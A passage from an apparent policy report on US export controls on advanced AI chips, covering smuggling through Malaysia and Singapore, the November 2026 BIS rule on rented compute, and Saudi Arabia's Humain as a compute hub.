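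This approach has produced charges that carry up to 20 years in prison. But it works only when Singapore can prove a false statement, and the evidence is often abroad. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025 attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, although less than 2 percent came from goods shipped there. Police can easily find the invoices, but they need Malaysian, American or Chinese records to trace the servers.

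Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked the country to track every shipment of Nvidia chips. On 14 July the trade ministry began requiring permits for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin, with at least 30 days' notice. The rule allowed officers to stop such shipments under Malaysian law, which they could not easily do when Shreya's servers passed through on their way to India and Russia.

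The permit rule makes it clear that honest traders must apply, but a smuggler who declares a server as something else will not. The rule also does not affect the renting of chips, because the chips never leave the country. About three and a half months after the rule began, Malaysia promised in its trade agreement with the United States to align with American controls.

Despite the two countries' measures, BIS tightened its own rules in November 2026, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in both.

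### What Nvidia did

Nvidia's public position changed as the evidence grew. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. In December 2025 a spokesperson promised to work with the government and customers to prevent "second-hand smuggling", according to GDN Online. By December 2026 Huang had acknowledged that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips abroad.

The company says its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner. He testified that the vetting of Megaspeed covered its engineering ability, financing, land and power, and the customer commitments it had from Alibaba. Such checks can show that a buyer is able to build and fill a data centre, but they are much less useful for establishing where the chips will be a year later.

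The "no sell" list stopped Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, but only after Megaspeed had built up billions of dollars in assets. Nvidia's halt to Southeast Asian shipments in November 2026 was far broader, keeping new chips from both suspected smugglers and operators in the region that had done nothing wrong.

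## The November 2026 rule on rented compute and five more countries

An American rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November 2026, four days before the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a D:5 country such as China. They also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Both requirements were still in force in early December.

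The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first but is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. The department was under criticism at the time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer it.

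The rule applies to data centres anywhere abroad that rent enough compute to customers headquartered in countries under American arms embargoes. A data centre in Frankfurt is covered if it rents enough compute to Alibaba. Some press reports misdescribed this, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which said the rule restricts exports to data centres in the embargoed countries. Chips for a data centre in Shanghai already needed a licence before the rule.

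### Why BIS regulates the chips and not the rental

In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network is not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, export law did not generally cover Chinese companies' rental of computing power in Malaysia.

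BIS has mostly kept that position and applied the new requirement to the hardware. Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) now covers anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, with "knowledge" that it will go to a data centre serving the restricted companies. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions.

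BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas its default under the headquarters test is to refuse. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting a large cluster in Malaysia than of owning one there.

### How much compute is "significant"

The requirement applies above a total of 12 million TPP, Morrison Foerster explains. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Nvidia's GB300 processors have a TPP of about 60,000 each, so 200 of them reach the threshold. They come in racks of 72, so two racks fall short, with a combined TPP of 8.6 million, and three exceed it, with 13 million.

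The larger of Alibaba's two recorded orders from Megaspeed, one of the largest known rentals, was about 130 times the threshold, but a developer can still do useful work below it. With 760 H800s, DeepSeek could have trained its V3 model in about five and a half months, instead of the two months it took with 2,048.

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of them. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies are over the limit.

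Unlinked sites count separately, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Training one large model across all ten would be very inefficient because the chips must constantly exchange results. Running a finished model on separate clusters is much easier. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than running finished models, although BIS says it is concerned about both.

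BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a customer sees, saying they did not pose the same security threat. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on recommendations. But it is hard to police, because the same chips can also train a language model and an operator may not be able to see what its customer is running.

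### Chips already in place

Under the EAR, a change in how someone uses a chip can count as a transfer even if the chip stays where it is, so BIS can apply the rule to hardware already delivered. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies, it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

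Data centres that provided this much compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by then, so a slow review could hurt them as much as a refusal.

BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 position could fairly object if BIS cut off its future supply because of contracts signed before the rule.

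### The five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the administration promised to do so. The removed parts include the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on exporting model weights. BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the older one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five countries to it. A company selling H100s to Poland no longer relies on a promise that the worldwide requirement won't be enforced, and the licences that sellers to Saudi Arabia were already seeking again have a clear legal basis.

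BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so the EAR still covers a chip from a Taiwanese plant wherever it goes, even to countries where ordinary sales need no licence. Without that scope, BIS would struggle to apply section 744.24 to a Taiwanese-made chip in Germany or Japan. American chips also remain covered after someone builds them into a foreign server, however small their share of its value.

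A company is excluded from the five-country requirement if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The seller must report sales made under the exclusion to BIS. The exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so renting compute above the threshold to Chinese companies can still require a licence.

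The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS gave a 30-day grace period to some shipments already on their way.

The rule also affects chip designers. When TSMC makes an advanced processor for a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume the processor is a controlled AI chip unless it has specific grounds to conclude otherwise. BIS has removed some of those grounds for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence. This will make it harder for a Malaysian start-up, or a Chinese company working through one, to have its own AI chip made in Taiwan.

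### A data centre in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has attracted many data centres. Suppose a Malaysian operator there plans a building with ten racks of GB300s. An American cloud company will own four racks and use them to serve Malaysian customers. The operator will own the other six and rent them to a Malaysian bank and a Chinese video company.

| Racks the Chinese company rents | TPP | Licence for the operator's six racks? | Licence for the American company's four racks? |
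|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8.6 million | Yes, because they are going to Malaysia | No, if the seller reports the sale |
| Three | 13 million | Yes, because of both Malaysia and the Chinese tenant | Probably, because of the Chinese tenant |
| Three, only for recommending videos | 13 million | Yes, because they are going to Malaysia | No, if the seller reports the sale |

The American company may need a licence in the second case because section 744.24 covers chips for a data centre that will serve restricted companies. On a literal reading, if a building has even one large Chinese tenant, every advanced chip bound for it needs a licence, including chips the tenant will never use. American companies would then have good reason to avoid sharing a building with large Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider housing the two groups at separate sites, which would work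 only if the sites are not linked.

The Chinese company might start with two racks and take over a third rack from the bank a year later. The operator would then need a new licence, even though no chips had moved. If the Chinese company wanted to own its racks, it would face the stricter headquarters test.

Rented-compute arrangements can involve several companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Under the rule, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence for a change of use. A landlord that provides only space and electricity may not know who the final customer is.

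### The first effects

A week after the rule took effect, server makers including Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. According to a Financial Times report cited in the Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), it was unclear whether the halt would end once the companies worked out how to comply. The report did not mention Brazil. If Nvidia is also holding back servers for American buyers, it is doing more than the rule requires, much as one commenter on the 2022 controls warned companies would.

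The credit rating agency Fitch expects data-centre investment in Asia-Pacific to slow and become more selective, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fitch* (2026). It expects the greatest pressure to fall on "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) that depend on Chinese customers. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *美國收緊晶片管制* lists the options Fitch sees for them: offering the compute to other customers at a discount, selling a slower service, or keeping their current Nvidia chips and going without newer ones. Each would probably reduce their revenue.

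Fitch also expects delays at data centres that are nearly finished. Operators usually buy chips and sign their final customers late in a project, so some already have a building and a loan but no guarantee of chips or customers.

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit, or about $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Only 55 of the country's 117 approved data centres were operating in November, so many of the others may still need chips.

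American companies should gain from their rivals' difficulties. Tan (2026), in *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*, suggests this may also cushion Malaysian construction companies, since American customers will still need buildings. Local operators face more risk over supplies and compliance. Malaysia would still host American-owned data centres but could lose much of its business selling compute.

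The Malaysian government has told data centres to comply with the American rules and in late November was preparing an advisory for them. Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Fitch expects the controls to speed up investment in domestic chips in China without reducing overall demand for compute. It does not expect Huawei's Ascend chips to quickly replace Nvidia's in data centres abroad. Chinese companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips may buy more Ascends at home, leaving even fewer for export.

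### How the United States chose the five

BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) says the restrictions on the four Southeast Asian countries are an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese companies used. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries.

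The public evidence of diversion is strongest for Malaysia and Singapore. It is weaker for Thailand, an alleged transit point in the Florida case. Megaspeed's subsidiaries imported chips into Indonesia, but that alone does not show diversion.

Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, since none of the main smuggling cases involves it. TikTok is planning a large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará, so American officials may have had Chinese demand in mind. But much of what TikTok would do there might fall under the exemption for recommender systems.

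India is not among the five, despite Shreya's shipments to Russia, and neither is Turkey. The selection seems to depend more on where Chinese companies obtain compute than on a country's general record of diversion. It does correct an oddity in the 2023 rule, which was stricter with Saudi universities than with Malaysian server traders.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS expects companies to do most of the checking. Data centres, chip plants and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or a D:5 country. This is easy when the customer is Apex, a known subsidiary of Alibaba, but much harder when it is a new Singaporean company owned by a trust in the British Virgin Islands. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had described renting as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, and they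 could still rent through a shell company.

The bureau has few people to verify the answers. According to the 2025 CNAS study of smuggling, BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centres, and an inspector who visits one can count the chips but cannot tell from the racks who is using them. For the five countries, BIS must now also review applications from every buyer that does not qualify for the American exclusion.

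Threatening countries with penalties may do more to curb evasion than inspections. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or moving a country to a less favourable Country Group, and could put the companies and people involved on the Entity List. Malaysia exports electronics to the United States, and losing access to that market could cost it more than losing Chinese tenants. But officials would have to decide whether a government had tolerated evasion or failed to find it.

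The rule should be easiest to enforce against the largest clusters, where it matters most. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs a lot of electricity, a large building and regular deliveries from Nvidia, so its owner would struggle to hide it and has much to lose. BIS is far less likely to notice an operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a customer hiding that it is Chinese.

### What location checks could add

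BIS could find diverted chips more easily if the chips regularly proved where they were. Nvidia built optional software for this in 2025, Reuters reported. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

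If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, which is consistent with Johor. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the secret key inside the chip.

The smuggler can also disconnect the chip. BIS would then know that something had changed, but chips can stop responding because they are faulty or because their data centre uses a private network. The method would still narrow the search. Singapore's police spent months trying to trace Megaspeed's servers after they left for Malaysia, and with regular replies from Johor they would have known much of what they were trying to find out.

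Location checks would not detect illegal renting, because a chip in Johor reports the same location whether Alibaba or a Malaysian bank is using it. To detect it, BIS would need records of customers and their workloads, like those G42 has offered to share in Abu Dhabi. The two methods work best together, since location checks could free inspectors to focus on tenants.

### Bills in Congress

None of the four main bills on AI chips had become law by early December 2026.

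| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block particular chip licences | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2; Senate Armed Services Committee added it to its defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bring some remote use of computers under export control law | House passed it; the Senate has its own version, S. 3519 |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on exported AI chips | Pending |
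| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking tools to China | Pending |

Lawmakers were pushing to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). That bill passes nearly every year, so the measures have a better chance of passing in it than in separate votes.

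The Remote Access Security Act would do the most to support the new rule. BIS's requirement covers overseas data centres, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Virginia. The bill is meant to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export controls. It would also give BIS a stronger legal basis if an operator cited the 2009 opinion to challenge the rule. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

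Operators can use the comment period, which closes on 19 January 2027, to ask BIS to raise the threshold or explain how it will count linked sites. Those with large Chinese customers must have their licences 29 days later, so they will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

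## Saudi Arabia as a compute hub, 2025 to December 2026

Saudi Arabia's AI data centres run on American chips under American conditions, and most of the large customers the kingdom has announced are American. A neutral compute hub would buy chips from the United States or China and rent them to customers from either side. Saudi foreign policy is closer to neutral, and commentators often describe it that way, because the kingdom sells oil to China, coordinates oil output with Russia and buys most of its major weapons from the United States and Europe.

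### Relations with Washington, Beijing, Moscow and Tehran

The kingdom leans towards the United States on defence. It hosts American forces at Prince Sultan Air Base, south-east of Riyadh. During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two governments signed a defence agreement and a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. President Donald Trump also named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, which makes it easier to buy arms but does not commit the United States to defend the country. The Commerce Department approved Humain's first large chip purchase during the same visit.

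Saudi Arabia has oil ties to two US rivals, China and Russia. China is its largest customer and bought roughly a quarter of its crude exports in 2024. Saudi Arabia has also set production targets with Russia through OPEC+ since 2016. The reported terms of the chip sales do not cover either relationship.

Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Iran in 2016 and restored them in March 2023, in a deal that China brokered. Iran strained that reconciliation during the 2026 war by firing on neighbours that host American forces. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased chip rules for the UAE, citing its "key role" in the American campaign, but left Saudi Arabia's rules unchanged. Humain said in September that construction was on schedule despite the war (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*).

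### What the kingdom accepted and refused

*Buying a brain*, published in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, gives a detailed account of the chip talks. It reports that Washington explicitly prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres. The two sides also negotiated how the kingdom would store the chips, who could access them and which network they would join. Riyadh submitted a detailed plan for the chips at Humain's sites, agreed to use them only for approved purposes, and discussed ways for American officials to monitor them.

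The kingdom rejected any arrangement that it thought compromised its "technological sovereignty", though Al Majalla does not list the proposals it turned down. The same article describes American companies managing Gulf data centres under American regulatory standards, which is hard to reconcile with sovereignty in any strong sense. The kingdom seems to have kept ownership of the hardware and the freedom to build its own Arabic models, while giving Washington a say in how the machines operate.

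The licence terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they bar Chinese customers altogether or only limit them. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the terms.

### Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The reported equipment ban covers the data centres that hold the American chips, so Chinese companies can still do other business in Saudi Arabia. Alibaba's cloud business entered the market in 2022 through a joint venture with the state-controlled telecoms company STC. The Chinese AI company SenseTime also formed a $206 million joint venture that year with a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023.

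American rules do not require Saudi Arabia to end these ventures, but the headquarters test and the American warning about Ascend chips make it hard for them to grow into large AI businesses.

Chinese models face fewer obstacles. Aramco, the state oil company, began running a DeepSeek model in a Saudi data centre in early 2025. Humain plans to offer an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters from December 2026, according to *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026). American rules would generally allow this even if the model were Chinese.

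### Announcements and deliveries

Humain has announced far more computing capacity than it has put into service.

| Plan | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years (November 2025) | BIS approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s; some chips had arrived by May 2026 |
| A 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's company xAI (November 2025) | Still a plan in November 2026 |
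| Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips that Amazon would run in Riyadh (November 2025) | Planned |
| AMD MI355X systems | In service by 31 August 2026 |
| About 27,000 Nvidia chips, drawing up to 84 megawatts (October 2026) | First 6,000 due to start arriving in late 2026, the rest in 2027 |
| A 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | Construction of the first 100 megawatts had begun by September 2026 |
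| A 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh | Out to tender in October 2026 |
| A 6-gigawatt campus | Humain had appointed an early contractor by September 2026 |

Humain plans to deploy the 600,000 chips in both Saudi Arabia and the United States. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that Humain expanded an earlier Saudi plan to include the American market. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, so comparing 600,000 with 35,000 overstates the gap between what Humain wanted and what BIS allowed. The announcement did not say how many chips would go to each country.

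The xAI site was to start with about 18,000 GB300s, which would help train future versions of Grok, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025). That is about half the amount BIS approved for Humain.

The AMD systems are the clearest case of delivery. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they were serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". If some of those customers are abroad, Humain is already selling compute across borders, though the announcement does not show how much.

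In the first phase of the October plan, Humain will install about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which will draw 14 megawatts. In the second, it will add about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, which will draw 70 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The second phase still depends on final agreements, and Humain has not said whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets.

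The second phase would probably also need another licence. Nvidia's published speeds imply a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 140,000 for each Rubin processor, so the phase comes to:

21,000 × 140,000 ≈ 2.9 billion TPP

The November 2025 approval covered about 2.1 billion if BIS counted each GB300 as one AI processor. BIS normally keeps licences confidential, so it may have granted Humain more since then without announcing them. If it has not, most of the October plan still needs BIS approval.

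Several of the data centres are at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that construction had started at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) put the contract for the 100-megawatt Riyadh site at about $1 billion. Computing equipment for that site would add about $2.8 billion, at the costs used earlier for a one-gigawatt site. The 6-gigawatt campus in MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) would be larger than the one planned in Abu Dhabi, but appointing a contractor to help with early design commits Humain to very little.

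Hancock cites official figures that put total Saudi data-centre capacity, for AI and everything else, at 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021. Humain's target for 2030 has varied between reports, from 1.9 gigawatts in September to 3 gigawatts in November. Even the lower figure would require it to build about four times the country's entire early-2026 capacity in less than five years.

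### Aramco's stake and the loans

On 1 November 2026 Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain, and the PIF kept the other 51 percent. Aramco is contributing AI and digital assets, along with about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

A week later Humain signed two loan agreements, together worth up to $667 million, with the state-owned National Infrastructure Fund. They are the first to follow a January framework for up to $1.2 billion and 250 megawatts (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026).

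According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million of the total is for chips that would draw about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Neither side has disclosed the interest rate or how much Humain has borrowed so far.

The chip loan would cover less than half of the computing equipment for 25 megawatts, which would cost about $700 million at the earlier estimate, so Humain would have to find the rest elsewhere. The larger grid loan is for power that Humain would need much later, since the chips that BIS approved in November 2025 need only about 70 megawatts. Nexithon Technologies interprets it as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. But a Saudi company's chip supply also depends on Washington, and Humain could end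 up paying for connections years before it has licences for the chips that would use them.

Aramco's cash and the two loans total about $3.3 billion. At $35 billion a gigawatt, that would build and equip about 93 megawatts, or 3 percent of the 3-gigawatt target. Humain is therefore looking for outside money. Hancock reports that the company is preparing to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. An adviser told Hancock that the PIF had made clear its companies must rely less on state capital.

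Soliman's second explanation to Hancock was that outside investors would prepare Humain for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. So far, however, Humain has sold almost half of itself to another company that the Saudi state controls, whereas G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American companies.

### Who buys the compute

Four of Humain's large customers or partners have a published size.

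| Customer or partner | Capacity | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, United States | 500 megawatts or more | Joint project announced |
| Together AI, United States | 250 megawatts | Partnership announced in August 2026 |
| Unnamed American company | 50 megawatts | Planned for June 2027, subject to final agreements |
| Nebius, Netherlands | Up to 50 megawatts | Preliminary agreement |

These total about 850 megawatts, and American companies account for about 800 of them. The total may be lower, because the unnamed customer in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) could be one of the other customers. Another 20 megawatts of the October plan would go to Humain's own cloud service.

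Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes Nebius as an anchor customer for the Red Sea site, where it would take up to half of the first 100 megawatts. Nebius was the Dutch parent of the Russian technology company Yandex until it sold its Russian business in 2024. It has its headquarters in Amsterdam, so the American restrictions on Russian companies do not apply to it.

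Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI models, was looking for places to build. Its chief executive, Vipul Prakash, said cancelled projects and local bans were making American capacity scarcer (Wright, 2026, *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*). Wright cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area and 7 percent strongly favoured them. Saudi Arabia can offer Together AI state support and sites away from that opposition. Both probably matter more than the small saving on Gulf electricity.

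Some of the demand for Saudi data centres comes from companies that receive Saudi investment. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, more than the cash Aramco is putting into Humain during the year. Hancock reports that Humain also plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more that will back only companies willing to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Customers gained through investment use capacity, but they are weaker evidence that the kingdom can compete on price or service.

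State companies will also use some of the compute. Aramco expects to run AI across its industrial operations on Humain's infrastructure, according to Arab News. A nearby data centre that it partly owns has advantages for Aramco whether or not foreign customers use it. Humain also needs capacity for its own Arabic model, ALLaM.

Amazon is building a $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia with three availability zones, which was due to open in December 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Amazon's UAE region also has three zones, and Iranian drones took two of them offline in March. A Saudi bank that wants protection against a similar attack would need a copy of its data in another country, which could conflict with its reasons for choosing a Saudi region.

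### The draft Global AI Hub Law

Foreign governments and companies may hesitate to keep sensitive data where Saudi courts and police could demand it. In April 2025 the Saudi authorities published a draft Global AI Hub Law to address this concern. It would allow "data embassies", which are data centres, or sealed-off parts of them, where a foreign country's law governs the data. The draft does not regulate AI, despite its name.

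Two law firm analyses, Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) and Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), explain how the three proposed types of hub would work.

| Type of hub | Who would run it | Whose law would govern the data |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, with sovereign immunities and privileges | That government's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
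| Extended | An approved operator that hosts data for a foreign government | That government's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Virtual | A service provider that hosts data for its customers | That of a foreign state approved by Saudi Arabia |

Kenya, for example, could back up its tax records abroad by signing an agreement with Riyadh and having Humain, if approved as an operator, store them in an extended hub. Kenyan law would govern who could read the records. A Saudi investigator who wanted a file would presumably have to ask Kenya, as if the server were in Nairobi.

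The draft addresses a real weakness, since Lokshin's World Bank study found that a lack of trust held back data-centre exporters more than power prices did. But it cannot change other countries' laws. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, a court can order an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even when the data are abroad. A government that fears American surveillance would therefore gain little from putting its data in a Saudi hub run by an American company.

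American export controls would also apply to chips in a hub. China could in principle agree with Riyadh to run a private hub under Chinese law, but BIS would presumptively refuse a licence for any leading American chips China wanted to install there. If a friendly government's private hub had sovereign immunity, American inspectors might need that government's consent to check the chips, while the export licence might require the operator to let them in. Washington and that government would have to settle this before the chips arrived.

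The public consultation closed on 14 May 2025. A year later the law was still a draft, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that the Saudi cabinet would have to choose a regulator to supervise the hubs. Until the law takes effect, it gives no foreign government or company any special protection.

### The legal position in December 2026

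Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, also places it in Group B, which allows some exceptions for less sensitive or low-value goods. Saudi Arabia is not in any of the A groups. The UAE had the same mixed status until July 2026.

The licence requirement for D:4 countries applies to Humain, to a Saudi university and to an American cloud company that wants to bring its own chips into Saudi Arabia.

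| Buyer of the most powerful chips | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main state-backed AI company | Humain needs a licence | G42 needs none until April 2027 | Needs a licence |
| Amazon or Microsoft | Needs a licence | Needs none | Needs none if the seller reports the sale |
| Local start-up | Needs a licence | Needs a licence unless BIS adds it to the approved list | Needs a licence |

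Microsoft can therefore ship a rack to Malaysia, which BIS says carries a higher than normal risk of diversion, with less paperwork than to Saudi Arabia. This is because BIS excluded American buyers from the requirement for the five added countries but not from the older D:4 requirement, which covers Saudi Arabia.

BIS could give Saudi Arabia the UAE's terms by moving it into A:5 and publishing a list of approved companies. Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS has not indicated whether it will repeat this approach. Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia already has a defence agreement and an AI partnership with Washington. It would still need to persuade BIS that it can stop chips from leaving the country and that it has done enough to deserve the same terms.

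A list would help most by reducing delays, which Soliman points out are expensive because chips are most valuable before the next generation arrives. If operators replace chips every four years, chips that sit waiting for a year could lose roughly a quarter of their useful life.

### What the limits on Chinese customers cost

The November 2026 rule on rented compute also covers Saudi data centres, with the same threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese and other restricted customers. Humain's licences may be stricter, since the kingdom agreed to approved uses.

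The lost market is large. The larger of Alibaba's two recorded orders from Megaspeed would have filled three-quarters of the capacity that BIS approved for Humain in November 2025. Chinese companies now losing access in Malaysia might have turned to the Gulf, but the limit applies there too.

Being unable to rent to Alibaba probably costs Humain little revenue for now. It has fewer approved chips than its American partners want, so it can rent the same racks to Together AI or xAI. The limit will cost more if Humain gets the hundreds of thousands of chips it has planned and American companies find enough capacity at home. American tenants could then bargain harder over price, because Humain would have lost its most obvious alternative customers.

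### Kazakhstan and India

Kazakhstan has tried to stay more neutral, joining both American and Chinese AI initiatives and welcoming Russian companies. Freedom Holding's order of up to 300 servers would bring Kazakhstan about 2,400 Nvidia B300 chips, equal to 7 percent of the number of GB300s that BIS approved for Humain. Advanced chips going to Kazakhstan need a licence because the country is in two of the D groups, including D:1.

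Kazakhstan has fewer chips than Saudi Arabia partly because it is open to Russian customers, but also because it has much less money to spend. India is a better test of whether Washington punishes a neutral foreign policy. It buys Russian oil, belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia, and did not join the sanctions over Ukraine. Yet BIS has put India in A:5 and in none of the D groups, so an Indian company can usually buy advanced chips without a licence. But if the company wants to rent a large cluster to Alibaba, its supplier needs the same permission as Humain's supplier.
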